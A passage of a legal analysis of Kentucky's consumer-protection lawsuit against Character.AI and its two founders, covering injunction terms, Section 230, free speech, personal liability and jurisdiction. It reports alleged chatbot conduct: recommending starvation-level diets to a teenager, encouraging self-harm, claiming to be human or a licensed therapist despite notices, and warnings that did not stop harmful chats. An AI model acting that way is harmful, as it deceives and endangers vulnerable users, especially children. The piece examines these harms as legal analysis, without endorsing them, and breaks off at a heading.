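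| No self-styled therapists or doctors | The company kept such characters and added disclaimers | Users create and name many of the characters |
| No chatbot claims to be human | Chatbots contradicted the notice that they weren't real | Pretending to be someone is the point of role-play |
| Parental consent for children's data | The company trained its model on children's conversations | The data act's consent rule applies to known children under 13 |
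| Accurate safety claims | Executives called the app safe while complaints came in | Which statements are factual promises and which are sales talk |

Filters would be the hardest to write into a court order. In the dieting example, the chatbot recommended 900 to 1,200 calories a day with 60 to 90 minutes of intense exercise to a reporter posing as a 16-year-old. A warning appeared only after the harmful replies and didn't end the conversation. Researchers for *60 Minutes* clicked past a suicide help message and kept chatting. A judge could address both failures by requiring the app to stop a conversation when its own warning system goes off.

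A ban on any reply that encourages self-harm would be simpler to write, but the company would probably break it quickly, because the model generates new text each time and nobody can check every reply in advance. The judge could instead require regular outside tests and set a maximum failure rate, though Coleman doesn't propose one.

Better age checks would help Kentucky on data consent. The data protection act treats information from "known" children under 13 as sensitive and requires a parent's consent to collect it. A company that accepts any birthdate knows which users are children in only a few cases, so it rarely has to get consent. Better checks would identify more children and require the company to get consent for them. The rule still wouldn't cover users aged 13 to 17, although Coleman often writes "minors" as if it did. He also doesn't ask the company to delete the conversations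 it has already collected or the models trained on them.

Item B applies only in Kentucky. To comply, the company could identify Kentucky users by their location and treat them differently, or apply the same rules everywhere. It could also choose to block the whole state, which would be the shutdown described in the headlines.

### Whom the order would bind

Coleman asks in items B and C that the injunction cover the three defendants and their employees, officers, directors, agents, successors, assigns (those who take over rights or property), affiliates, subsidiaries, and "parent or controlling entities", as well as anyone acting in concert with them.

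An injunction doesn't necessarily bind everyone it lists. Courts generally limit it to the parties, the people who act for them, and outsiders who know about the order and help a party break it. In *Regal Knitwear v. NLRB* (1945), the US Supreme Court considered an order addressed to a company's "successors and assigns" and held that whether it bound a particular buyer depended on the buyer's actual relationship to the company, not on those words alone. A court could easily bind a buyer that knew about the injunction and kept running the same app, but not one that bought only office equipment. Dozens of states later sought protective conditions on any sale of the business.

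Google is the obvious candidate for a "controlling entity", but the case is weak because Google never bought Character.AI and Kentucky didn't sue Google. A Google spokesman told Horwitz that Google had no role in developing Character.AI's products. Even if a court found that Google was a controlling entity, item B concerns only Character.AI, so Google could keep using the licensed technology in its own products.

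The founders can't fix the app because they no longer run it. Coleman himself describes Shazeer as the company's former chief executive and De Freitas as its former president, and neither has been able to order an age check there since August 2024. A judge could forbid them to relaunch or promote the app without safeguards, or to help a successor evade an order, but such a ban would matter only if they became involved again.

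Shazeer and De Freitas could cite *United States v. W. T. Grant* (1953), in which the government sued a man for sitting on the boards of competing companies. He resigned from the boards after the suit began. The US Supreme Court held that his resignation didn't make the case moot, so a court could still decide it. But it also held that the trial judge could refuse an injunction because there was too little risk that he would do it again. Shazeer and De Freitas had left their posts more than 16 months before Kentucky sued.

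Item B wouldn't affect Shazeer's new job at OpenAI, because it covers only Character.AI. Read literally, item C might, because it forbids the defendants to continue violating the KCPA and doesn't name a product. But an injunction that bound Shazeer on those terms at every employer would be the kind of general order that courts refuse to issue. The injunction therefore threatens the founders much less than the penalties do.

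### The company had already changed the app

Character Technologies can argue that an injunction is unnecessary because it had already removed open-ended chat for users who declared an age under 18. One journalist's test gives this argument some support. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behavior Kentucky described and couldn't. A chatbot that behaves well in a few conversations may not do so in millions, but the result suggests that the app in October 2026 was different from the one in Coleman's examples.

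Coleman answers that the company could undo its voluntary changes. The statute covers someone who "has used" an unlawful practice, so stopping doesn't prevent a suit. Under W. T. Grant, stopping doesn't normally end a case either. Otherwise a company could stop when sued, get the suit dismissed, and start again. That decision concerned a federal statute, so a Kentucky judge could give it less weight, but the reasoning applies here.

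The company's better argument is that there is little risk of a repeat. Kentucky has good evidence that the earlier safety measures fell short, but weaker evidence about the later ones. According to Horwitz, the chats in the unredacted complaint date from 2025, so they show harmful replies after the company's first big round of safety changes in 2024. It is unclear how people produced those chats. Coleman doesn't say whether the *60 Minutes* researchers used a false age to get in before or after the November deadline for removing minors.

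Other states shared his concern about reversal. In October 2026, a coalition of 40 attorneys general warned that the restrictions on minors were voluntary and incomplete and that a future buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A change of owner is a reason to want a court order, since a new owner might need revenue more than the old owner's reputation for caution.

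If the company really intends to keep children out of open-ended chat, as it has promised, it also can't easily argue that an order to do so would ruin its business. It could still object to the risk of a $25,000 penalty each time a determined 15-year-old got past the age check. A judge could address that by requiring a reasonable system rather than perfect results.

### Section 230

Section 230 doesn't protect anyone who is even partly responsible for creating the material at issue, so most of the dispute is about who creates a chatbot's replies.

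The Kentucky Attorney General argues that much of his case concerns the company's own safety claims and its decision to release the product to children, not the content of chats. He separately argues that the company's own model generates the replies, citing a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* article which concludes that Section 230 probably doesn't protect text produced by generative AI.

Character Technologies could reply that users contribute a great deal, since they write the character's description and sample dialogue and steer the conversation. That seems unlikely to be enough. Even if a user asked for a cruel character, the model still generated the words, and the company loses the protection if it is even partly responsible for them.

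The company would have a stronger defense if Kentucky asked it to police material that users write themselves. If a user names a character "Licensed Psychologist" and writes a profile full of false credentials, the profile is the user's text, much like a post on a social network. An order to remove it looks more like the liability that Section 230 forbids. Kentucky could avoid the problem by aiming the order at the model's replies, for example by requiring the company to stop its chatbots from claiming professional qualifications during a conversation.

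The defendants in the Garcia case in Florida relied mostly on free speech and on the argument that the app isn't a product. Section 230 isn't among the main defenses that *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) lists from that case. It is hard to combine with a free speech defense, because a company that says someone else wrote the words can't easily claim them as its own expression. Coleman has the reverse problem, because the more he insists that the company wrote every reply, the more those replies look like the company's speech.

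### Whether a chatbot's replies are speech

The First Amendment limits what a court can order someone to say or stop saying. In Megan Garcia's lawsuit, the defendants argued that it barred all of her claims because users have a right to receive what the chatbots produce.

Judge Anne Conway rejected that argument for the time being in an order signed on 20 May 2025. According to Moen, she agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She let most of the claims go ahead. Courthouse News reported that she had found language models "are not speech", which overstates her ruling. In the passage it quotes, Conway faults the defendants for comparing chatbots to protected media without explaining how they are alike. The Free Speech Center more accurately reports that she was deciding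 only for "this stage".

Conway also allowed the product liability claims where they concerned defects in the app rather than "ideas or expressions" within it. Her examples of defects were the lack of age checks and reporting tools. Kentucky could use the same distinction to defend an order requiring age checks or parental controls. An order requiring a filter that blocks particular topics would be harder to defend this way, because the filter would act on the expressions themselves.

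Free speech advocates objected to the ruling. Law professor Goldman argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that it is plainly wrong to doubt that chatbot output is speech, since speech means stringing words together. He considers it an open question who the speaker is. He also rejects the ruling's distinction between an app's defects and the ideas it expresses, because an app's design is part of its maker's expression and nobody can discuss the alleged defects without discussing what the chatbot says. He cites *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which a federal court in Illinois dismissed claims about addictive video games partly on First Amendment grounds.

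The free speech group FIRE filed a brief urging higher courts to step in early. The digital rights group EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that chatbot output can carry the expressive choices of developers and users, and that without protection a government could ban chatbots that criticize it. But TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued that a language model's output isn't speech because no human intends to express it. The clinic describes the text as the product of statistical methods.

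Garcia settled before any higher court resolved the dispute. On 15 October 2026 she dismissed her claims with prejudice, which means she can't bring them again. In a survey of chatbot harm cases up to 25 October, Moen counts Conway's order as the only substantive ruling. Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, issued it at an early stage of the case, so it doesn't bind a Kentucky court.

Kentucky doesn't need to win the argument that chatbot replies aren't speech, and building its case on that argument would be risky. EFF's example of a ban on critical chatbots gives a judge good reason to be wary of it. The state would do better to argue that particular terms of the injunction are lawful even if the replies are speech, and some terms are much easier to defend than others.

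An order against false safety claims would be the easiest to defend, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial advertising. It's less certain that a court could require age checks. Goldman wrote that the government couldn't require them online at all, but that was before June 2025, when the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify visitors' ages (*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*). That decision helps Kentucky with sexual chats, though Character.AI isn't a pornography site and most of its conversations may be harmless.

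Content filters would face the most serious challenge, particularly for violence. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, and role-play chats have much in common with games. Judges are also more suspicious of orders that forbid speech in advance than of damages awarded afterward. Kentucky's best case would be for a filter that blocked only sexual conversations with children and replies that urge a particular user to commit suicide or self-harm.

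## The legal case for holding the two founders personally liable

Coleman seeks the same relief from Shazeer and De Freitas as from Character.AI, which they left in August 2024. He has to show why the two former executives should be personally liable for the company's conduct, and why a Kentucky court has jurisdiction over them, since both live in California.

### Whom Kentucky sued

Coleman's office announced that the company, its owners and its product had broken Kentucky law, according to WNKY's *AG Coleman sues AI chatbot company in relation to child safety*. "Owners" is too broad, because the only owners he sued were the two founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz also had stakes in the company. He also didn't sue Google, or Dominic Perella and Karandeep Anand, the executives who ran the company after the founders. Anand made three of the six public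 safety statements on Coleman's list, while Shazeer made one and De Freitas made none.

A corporation is legally a separate person. It owns property and owes debts in its own right, and its shareholders normally risk only the money they put in. Abramson (2012), in *Inter-Tel Technologies, Inc. v. Linn Station Properties, LLC*, a Kentucky Supreme Court decision, gives two historical reasons for this protection: it let people without great personal wealth start businesses, and it encouraged investors to take risks that benefited the public. Officers get similar protection, so a chief executive who signs a lease for the company doesn't personally owe the rent.

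To hold Shazeer and De Freitas personally liable, Coleman must prove more than that the company broke the law and that they founded it, owned shares and held the top jobs. He relies on two theories. Under participation or control, a founder is liable if he took part in the unlawful practice or had authority to control it. Under alter ego, he is liable if he and the company were so merged that a court should ignore the difference between them.

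### Participation or control

The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that each founder, "acting alone or in concert with others", formulated, directed, controlled, had the authority to control, or participated in the practices described in the complaint. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, has long used almost the same sentence in its own lawsuits against executives.

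Federal courts have a test for when individuals are liable for a company's unlawful practices. A leading decision is *FTC v. Amy Travel Service* (1989), in which the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld a judgment against two men whose business sold vacation packages by phone. The Federal Trade Commission must first prove that the company broke the law. It can then get an injunction against an individual who participated directly in the unlawful practice or had authority to control it. Serving as an officer and helping to make company policy are evidence of that authority.

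To make the individual repay consumers, the agency also has to prove that he knew the company's claims were false, was recklessly indifferent to whether they were true, or strongly suspected fraud and deliberately avoided finding out. It doesn't have to prove that he intended to defraud anyone.

Authority to control would be easy to prove for the period before August 2024, when Shazeer was chief executive and De Freitas was president. Coleman also alleges that Shazeer had direct authority over product safety, interface design and data collection, and that De Freitas supervised the release of the language model and directed employees and contractors.

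Whether the founders personally participated has to be assessed separately for each practice. Coleman alleges that both men personally coded and designed a substantial portion of the model. That helps his claim that the product was unfair to children, and perhaps his claim about using children's conversations as training data. It helps the deception claim much less, because writing code doesn't mislead parents. For that claim, he needs evidence of who made or approved the safety promises.

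If a Kentucky judge adopted the federal test, an injunction against the founders would be the easiest remedy for Coleman to get, because their authority over the company alone could support it. But it is also the remedy he needs least, since they no longer run the app. To get civil penalties, he would still have to prove a willful violation, so what each man knew would still matter.

### Does the federal test apply in Kentucky?

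It is unclear whether Kentucky courts use the FTC test in cases under the KCPA. Coleman cites no Kentucky decision that does. The act lets him sue "any person" who uses an unlawful practice, and it defines a person to include individuals. But its general provisions don't specify when an officer is liable for a practice the company carried out.

The Kentucky Attorney General's office has made similar allegations before. In *KYOAG v. BG Treeman* (2023), a complaint that invoked the state's emergency price-gouging law, the office alleged that a business's principal owner had authority to control the business and had either taken part in the unlawful conduct or known about it and done nothing. The complaint shows how the office argues for personal liability, but not whether a court would accept the argument. The allegation against Shazeer and De Freitas is broader because it treats authority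 to control as sufficient, without knowledge or participation.

The founders have a good argument from other parts of the same chapter of Kentucky law. Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Liability of officers, owners, directors and shareholders of companies* (2025) expressly addresses the liability of people behind companies that sell funerals in advance, if they knew the company was breaking trust-fund rules and failed to act. The table of contents in the Kentucky General Assembly's *Kentucky Revised Statutes* also lists a section on the liability of a loan broker's "principal". Legislators evidently knew how to write a rule about the people behind a company. The Kentucky Court of Appeals reasoned the same way when it rejected daily penalties in the American National case.

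The founders could draw a similar argument from a 1989 case about a mining company. The Kentucky Supreme Court held the company's sole shareholder responsible for a mining violation, but Abramson notes that the court relied on language about individual liability in the penalty statute. The KCPA's penalty section has no such language about officers.

I think the argument has limits, because the funeral provision covers people who knew about a violation and failed to act. It may have been needed to reach passive owners, but that doesn't mean an executive who personally carries out a deceptive practice is safe from liability. Kentucky judges are also willing to look at federal consumer law. In the American National appeal, they quoted a US Supreme Court decision about penalties for violating an FTC order.

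Coleman may not need the federal test for everything. American law generally holds people liable for their own wrongs, even those they commit at work. A delivery driver who runs someone over is liable along with his employer. Kentucky's corporation statute has a similar rule for shareholders. They aren't liable for the corporation's acts or debts, but they can become liable through their "own acts or conduct". Abramson adds in a footnote, quoting a law professor, that a creditor who has actually been defrauded can sue the responsible shareholders directly.

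This rule is safer for Coleman than the federal one, but it covers less. It would let him pursue Shazeer over the January 2023 remark that the product would help lonely and depressed people, and over any release decision Shazeer personally made. It wouldn't make either founder liable for another employee's misleading web page just because he could have taken it down.

### What the founders knew

Most of Coleman's evidence of what the founders knew comes from their time at Google. If Google did hold back Meena and LaMDA over safety, as he alleges, the founders were well placed to know, since they had helped build both.

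Coleman also cites the founders' own research, in a version of "LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications" dated 10 February 2022, which both founders co-wrote. One of the researchers' aims was to prevent harmful suggestions. They found that safety improved when they filtered the model's possible replies with a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, trained on a small amount of human-labeled data. They called this a promising approach. Coleman alleges that Character.AI opened to the public seven months after that version of the paper, without the further work needed to meet its minimal safety objectives.

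The paper is useful evidence that the founders knew chatbots could make harmful suggestions, but weaker evidence that they ignored the problem. Coleman doesn't identify the unfinished work, and the paper was about Google's model, not the one Character.AI used at launch. To prove the allegation, he would need records of what the startup tested before September 2022.

Shazeer's interviews are better evidence of haste. In January 2023 he compared the work to alchemy and said the most fun part was to "throw something out there and let people use it however they want". In April he said the plan was to "launch as fast as we can". A jury might find these remarks callous after hearing about Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta. But many startup founders talk this way, and neither remark mentions children or any known danger to them.

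Coleman claims more than his quotations support. He says Shazeer publicly acknowledged that Google considered the technology "too dangerous to release", but gives no source for the quoted words. In the April interview that Coleman does quote, Shazeer guessed that large companies hold back because they weigh the risks against the possible gains. The risk he meant could be danger to users or embarrassment for Google.

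Coleman also alleges that "prior exposure" to the Lemoine controversy over LaMDA gave the founders actual knowledge of the psychological dangers. The founders had already left Google when the controversy broke, but he can still make a weaker version of this argument because it was widely reported three months before Character.AI opened to the public.

Several of the allegations about what the founders knew are made on "information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they believe something but don't yet have direct evidence for it. This is normal at the start of a case, particularly when the evidence is in the defendants' files. However, one of these allegations makes little sense as written. Coleman says each founder was aware of "the violations of consumer protection laws" when he invented and released the product, but there could be no violations before the product existed. Coleman presumably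 means that the founders could foresee violations.

The unredacted complaint of October 2026 doesn't seem to strengthen the case for holding the founders personally liable, because the January version had no redactions in its paragraphs on their roles and knowledge.

Coleman has a plausible case against Shazeer because inexcusable carelessness is enough for a willful violation. Shazeer knew that his former employer had held back similar technology, released his own version quickly, and four months later recommended it for lonely and depressed people. His lawyers could answer that he was making an optimistic prediction, because he said the product was "going to be" helpful.

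The case against De Freitas is thinner. Coleman quotes nothing that De Freitas said or wrote by himself, in public or inside the company. The knowledge allegations about him depend almost entirely on Meena and LaMDA.

### Alter ego and the single enterprise

Coleman's alter ego allegation takes up two paragraphs. He alleges that each defendant was the "agent, servant, partner, joint venturer, and/or alter ego" of the others and, on information and belief, that all three were a single enterprise with a unity of interest. If he proved this, a court could pierce the corporate veil, which means making the founders pay what the company owes without deciding what either man personally did.

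The Inter-Tel decision is an example of successful veil piercing. A small Kentucky company, ITS, rented an office in Louisville. An Arizona group bought ITS and took over its business so completely that ITS had no bank account and couldn't pay its bills. Customers' payments went into an account the group controlled. The group's top company paid ITS's employees, and nobody could produce properly signed records showing that ITS had held or waived its annual meetings. When the landlord complained about unpaid rent and repairs, the group's lawyer replied that ITS had no assets and invited the landlord to take a default judgment against it. The landlord got one for $332,900, then sued the two companies above ITS.

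Abramson set out a two-part test in upholding the judgment against those companies:

- The owners dominated the corporation so much that it lost its separate existence.
- Continuing to treat it as separate would sanction fraud or promote injustice.

Kentucky courts no longer require actual fraud, but the injustice must be more than a creditor's failure to get paid. Abramson gave courts long lists of factors for assessing domination and singled out three as the most important: grossly inadequate capital, a serious failure to keep the corporation separate and follow legal formalities, and a high degree of control over daily operations.

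Owning and running a business isn't enough to make someone personally liable. Abramson discusses a 1979 case in which a married couple's card and gift shop failed, owing money to a bank. The court refused to make the couple pay, even though they were the only shareholders. They had followed the formalities, including adopting a corporate resolution to approve the borrowing, and the bank could have asked for their personal signatures.

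Coleman offers facts on control but almost none on the other factors. He doesn't allege that the founders mixed company money with their own, used its property as theirs, or skipped board meetings. The closest thing to a missed formality is the company's failure to file an annual report, which led Kentucky to revoke its authority to do business in the state on 12 October 2024, two months after the founders had left.

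Coleman's description of Shazeer as a majority shareholder also looks doubtful. At the price of the Google deal, more than half the shares would have been worth over $1.25 billion, but Shazeer reportedly made only hundreds of millions. He might have had most of the votes without most of the shares, or owned more of the company earlier. In either case, he shared ownership with outside investors, who usually insist on proper accounts.

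Lack of capital is no easier to show. Courts generally ask whether a company had enough money when it started, not whether it ran out later, and Character Technologies raised $150 million within about two years of its founding. Under an exception in the Inter-Tel opinion, though, early funding doesn't count if capital later moved from the company to a controlling shareholder. Coleman could argue that the Google deal fits this exception because it enriched the founders and left the company too weak to answer for its conduct. But he would have to show that the money the founders received had belonged to the company, which he doesn't allege.

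Dinsmore's *Kentucky Court of Appeals Confirms LLCs Are Subject to Veil Piercing*, a law firm's account of a more recent ruling, describes the kind of evidence he lacks. The parent company in that case had swept its subsidiary's bank accounts and sold the subsidiary's assets to pay the parent's own creditors, and allegedly kept ordering services knowing that nobody would pay for them. Another law firm, SKO (2026), calls piercing exceptionally difficult to apply and quotes a description of it as, like lightning, "rare, severe, and unprincipled".

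The best precedent for Coleman may be a 1952 gambling case. A Mrs. Sweeney lost $1,535 at a supposed veterans' club, and her husband sued under a law that let a gambler's creditors recover three times the losses. Kentucky's highest court disregarded the corporation and held its three founders liable because they had set it up to hide illegal gambling. A court could apply the same reasoning to any company that exists to break the law, but Character.AI was a real entertainment business with millions of users.

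The founders could also argue that Delaware's test applies instead of Kentucky's, because courts often decide whether to pierce the veil under the law of the state of incorporation. Character Technologies is incorporated in Delaware, while ITS was a Kentucky corporation. Delaware courts are at least as reluctant to pierce the veil as Kentucky's. But Delaware's corporation law, like Kentucky's, makes an exception for a shareholder's own acts, so this argument would weaken the alter ego theory much more than a claim about what Shazeer did himself.

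Still, Coleman had good reason to include the two paragraphs. In a 1983 case, the Kentucky Supreme Court declined to pierce the veil partly because the plaintiff hadn't specifically asked for it in the complaint. Kentucky's rules require only a short and plain statement of a claim, so Coleman can plead the theory now and look for bank records later. I expect the theory to fail on the facts he has offered so far.

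### What happened after they left

Much of the evidence against the company comes from after August 2024, when the founders had left.

| Evidence | Date | Founders running the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Website opens to the public | September 2022 | Yes |
| Shazeer's remark about lonely and depressed people | January 2023 | Yes |
| Juliana Peralta's death | November 2023 | Yes |
| Safety promises and content policy on the website | Early 2024 | Yes |
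| Sewell Setzer's death | February 2024 | Yes |
| Article on pro-anorexia chatbots | November 2024 | No |
| User complaints to the company | March and June 2025 | No |
| Anand's three safety statements | July to October 2025 | No |
| Newly unredacted chats | 2025 | No |
| *60 Minutes* tests of the age check | Late 2025 | No |

WNKY mistakenly dates Juliana Peralta's death to 2025, which would put it after the founders' departure.

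The two deaths are therefore relevant to the founders, but neither has an obvious connection to Kentucky, and Coleman doesn't allege that either founder knew about them before leaving Character.AI. The chats about self-harm and starvation that Horwitz reported in October 2026 are vivid, and some of the users were allegedly children, but they are harder to tie to the founders because they took place in 2025, when both men were working for Google.

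Coleman could argue that the founders built the defects into the product and that they were still there in 2025. This argument works better for the basic idea of a human-like companion that keeps people talking than for the model that generated the words. If the company had switched to open models by 2025, as it reportedly planned at the time of the Google deal, the founders' code may not have produced the chatbot's replies. Coleman would need to establish which model ran each chat.

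The founders' departure date also limits their penalties. Three of the six public statements date from their time at the company: Shazeer's remark, the website's safety promises and the content policy. If a court counted only those, held Shazeer responsible for all three and found each one willful, he could owe at most $6,000 in civil penalties. De Freitas could owe $4,000 for the two website statements. Other decisions, such as the launch or marketing emails, would add to these totals. The generous counting rules of April 2026 probably wouldn't, because both men had left long before then. The requested disgorgement could cost them much more if Coleman can trace their earnings to Kentucky users.

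### Kentucky's long-arm statute

Franklin Circuit Court must first have personal jurisdiction, meaning power over each defendant. For people outside the state, the analysis starts with Kentucky's long-arm statute, KRS 454.210.

Until 2024, the plaintiff's claim had to arise from one of the activities listed in the statute, such as doing business in Kentucky or causing an injury there. The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to civil procedure* replaced this with a much broader rule, effective 15 July 2024. Under the current text, *Personal jurisdiction of courts over nonresident*, a court can exercise jurisdiction on any basis that the Kentucky and US constitutions allow. The listed activities are now only examples, and one of them now includes designing or marketing a product outside Kentucky that people use inside it, which fairly describes what the founders allegedly did.

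Coleman seems to have worked from the statute's old layout. He cites subsection (2)(a), which used to contain the whole list and now contains only "transacting any business". The mistake shouldn't hurt his case, since the listed examples don't limit the court.

The date of the change could cause more trouble because the new text took effect less than three weeks before the Google deal, after nearly everything the founders did at the company. They could argue that the old, narrower version applies to them. Coleman would answer that he sued in 2026 and that the statute governs what a court can do now. Even if he wins that point, he still has to satisfy the US Constitution.

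### Kentucky's power over two Californians

The Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment protects people from having to defend lawsuits in a state with which they have too little connection. A state's courts can hear any claim against someone who lives there. This is called general jurisdiction, and California courts have it over Shazeer and De Freitas. Coleman alleges that all three defendants had "continuous and systematic contacts" with Kentucky, the traditional phrase for general jurisdiction, but he has little chance of establishing general jurisdiction over the two men.

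Kentucky needs specific jurisdiction over the founders, which depends on the connection between the defendant, the state and the claim. *Robert Braun v. Bearman Industries, LLC* (Bisig, 2025), a Kentucky Supreme Court decision, gives the current three-part test. The defendant must have purposefully acted in Kentucky or purposefully caused a consequence there, the claim must arise from that activity or consequence, and the connection must be strong enough to make jurisdiction reasonable.

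Braun said a small pistol he had bought from a Lexington pawnshop went off with the safety on and badly injured his hand. Its maker, a Utah company, sold guns to distributors in five other states and said it did no business in Kentucky, though Kentucky shops stocked many of its guns. The court held that a manufacturer doesn't submit to Kentucky's courts merely by knowing that distributors will send its products there. It must also do something that shows an intent to serve the Kentucky market, such as advertising there, designing a product for that market, or arranging for a distributor to sell there.

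Character Technologies has much closer ties to Kentucky than the gunmaker did. It gave Kentuckians accounts, sold them subscriptions and collected their conversations. It registered to do business in the state on 2 August 2023, with an agent in Frankfort. A court would probably have little difficulty finding jurisdiction over the company.

But a company's contacts with a state don't automatically give that state's courts jurisdiction over its executives. In *Calder v. Jones* (1984), the US Supreme Court allowed an entertainer to sue a reporter and an editor from Florida in California over an article about her life there, because they had aimed the article at California, where they knew she lived and worked. The Court said their jobs didn't protect them from jurisdiction, but that judges must assess each defendant's contacts individually. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the Court refused to let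 two travelers sue a Georgia police officer in Nevada for seizing their gambling money at the Atlanta airport. The officer knew they had ties to Nevada, but had done nothing there himself.

Coleman's allegations about the founders are nearly all about national conduct. He says Shazeer directed his conduct "toward the United States marketplace, including the Commonwealth of Kentucky", raised money for a nationwide release, and put the app in stores that people in all fifty states could use. He also says Shazeer expected Kentuckians to use it, but under the *Braun* decision that expectation isn't enough. In the public version, Coleman doesn't describe either founder traveling to Kentucky, advertising specifically to Kentuckians, or making a decision about Kentucky.

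Even the presence of Kentucky users is partly an inference. Coleman alleges that the company tracks its US users by platform and age group, and that those users must include Kentuckians because the company excluded no state. That is surely true, but the same reasoning applies to any other state. If it were enough, every state could bring the founders of every popular app into its courts.

There is also a respectable argument for jurisdiction. An app's designers reach a child in Louisville directly rather than through a distant chain of wholesalers, and they can block a state if they want to. The federal appeals court that covers Kentucky has held that a company officer can face jurisdiction over conduct in which he was actively and personally involved, even if he was acting for the company. Kentucky's own courts don't have to follow that court, but Bisig drew on its decisions. If Shazeer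 did control product safety and data collection, his role went well beyond holding a title.

The allegations about De Freitas contain an error, apparently copied from the section on Shazeer. After describing De Freitas's work on Meena, Coleman says that the injuries to Kentuckians arose from "Shazeer's personal decisions and directives" and concludes that jurisdiction over De Freitas is fair. Coleman can correct this, but as written, the complaint gives Shazeer's conduct as the reason for suing De Freitas in Kentucky.

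Coleman has the burden of proving jurisdiction. If the judge doesn't hold an evidentiary hearing, Coleman needs only a prima facie showing, or enough evidence to support jurisdiction on its face. The outcome of the Braun case may also help him. The gunmaker had ignored requests for documents for about a year, and the Kentucky Supreme Court ruled that the trial judge had dismissed the company too early. Braun was entitled to an ample opportunity to gather evidence about the company's ties to Kentucky.

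That gives Coleman a reasonable basis to ask for emails and testimony before a judge decides whether to dismiss the founders from the case. The most useful question might be who signed or approved the company's Kentucky registration in August 2023. If it was Shazeer or De Freitas, Coleman would have at least one deliberate act directed at the state, although a routine filing alone might not be enough. He could also ask whether either man saw usage figures by state or approved marketing that reached Kentucky.

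Under the alter ego theory, if a court found that the founders and the company were really one, it could treat the company's Kentucky contacts as the founders' own. But Coleman would then need the evidence about money and formalities that his complaint lacks.

If the court dismissed the founders for lack of jurisdiction, it would leave open whether they had done anything wrong, and Kentucky could try to sue them in California. But the state might not be able to obtain the penalties there. Under an old rule, one state's courts don't have to enforce another state's penal laws, and the founders could argue that this rule covers a civil penalty payable to Kentucky.

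## How other courts have treated technology founders and chief executives, 2024 to 2026

Others had sued technology leaders along with their companies before Coleman did. New Mexico had sued Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Meta, and families had sued Zuckerberg, Shazeer, De Freitas, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Florida sued Altman about five months after Kentucky filed.

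News reports often make such cases sound further along than they are. A plaintiff can name a defendant in a few lines of a complaint. If the defendant moves to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would add up to a valid claim. A plaintiff who survives that motion still has to prove the allegations. Defendants settle for many reasons, including legal costs and bad publicity, and usually without admitting wrongdoing. Only a judge's or jury's finding of liability establishes that the person broke the law.

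### Zuckerberg in the federal social media cases

The federal courts combined hundreds of lawsuits against Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat before one judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. The plaintiffs claimed that the companies had designed their platforms to make children use them compulsively. In 25 of the cases, they also sued Mark Zuckerberg personally, accusing him of concealing and misrepresenting the dangers.

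The plaintiffs relied on Zuckerberg's reassuring public statements, some of them in testimony to Congress. The most concrete, according to Judge Rogers in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant Mark Zuckerberg’s Motion to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* (2024), was that Meta didn't let children under 13 sign up. But at the hearing, the plaintiffs' lawyers confirmed that their clients were suing only over what Zuckerberg had left out, not over any false statements.

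That made the case much harder, because silence counts as misrepresentation only if the person had a duty to speak. The plaintiffs argued that Zuckerberg had this duty because he knew far more than they did about the harm to minors, had told the public only part of the story, and was famous. On 15 April 2024, Rogers rejected these arguments under the laws of 13 states, which did not include Kentucky. Knowing more or telling only part of the story can create a duty between people who do business together or have some special relationship, but no plaintiff had dealt with Zuckerberg personally. The argument from fame failed because it would impose a duty on anyone the public recognizes.

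Rogers let the plaintiffs try again with a theory they had raised late, that Zuckerberg was liable as a corporate officer who took part in Meta's wrongdoing. They then called him the "guiding spirit" of the concealment, according to Insurance Journal (2024), and said he had ignored repeated warnings from inside the company. On 7 November 2024 she again dismissed the claims against him.

*FTC Take Note* (2024), by the law firm ZwillGen, summarizes the plaintiffs' arguments. They alleged that Zuckerberg controlled the design of Meta's products, knew about the risks, denied money for child safety, and rejected proposals such as a ban on face filters that imitate plastic surgery. Rogers answered that because the plaintiffs had accused Meta of concealment, they needed to show that Zuckerberg had ordered, approved or joined in it. Refusing to ban a filter may have been a bad decision, but it didn't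 hide information. She also held that control of the company wasn't enough, because treating it as enough would "dissolve the distinction between a chief executive and the corporation".

Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Avoids Personal Liability in Meta Addiction Suits* (2024) reports that chief executives of large companies are generally hard to hold personally responsible because corporate law has traditionally shielded them.

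Meta itself fared worse before Rogers, who had ruled three weeks earlier on claims by a coalition of states, including Kentucky, that sued the company in October 2023. Goldman (2025), in *Recapping Three Social Media Addiction Opinions from Fall (Catch-Up Post)*, quotes her conclusion that Meta's alleged campaign of deception "fits readily" within the states' consumer protection laws, though Section 230 blocked many of their claims about design features. The states quoted Zuckerberg at length but didn't sue him.

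The most damaging part of the November ruling for Coleman is that control isn't enough. He alleges that authority to control the company's practices is sufficient, as it can be under the federal test for an injunction. ZwillGen calls that test "very similar" to the one Rogers applied, but the two tests differ on this point. A Kentucky judge who followed Rogers would want to know what Shazeer and De Freitas each did. Rogers was applying other states' misrepresentation law, not the KCPA, so a Kentucky judge could also reasonably decline to follow her.

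Coleman's claims fit a founder better than the claims against Zuckerberg did. He quotes something Shazeer said to promote the app, whereas the federal plaintiffs no longer relied on false statements. He also alleges that releasing the product to children was unfair in itself. If the unlawful practice is the design or the release, designing the model or deciding to release it counts as taking part in it. The eight omissions Coleman lists would be harder to attribute to either founder, for much the same reason that the omissions claim against Zuckerberg failed.

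### Zuckerberg in New Mexico

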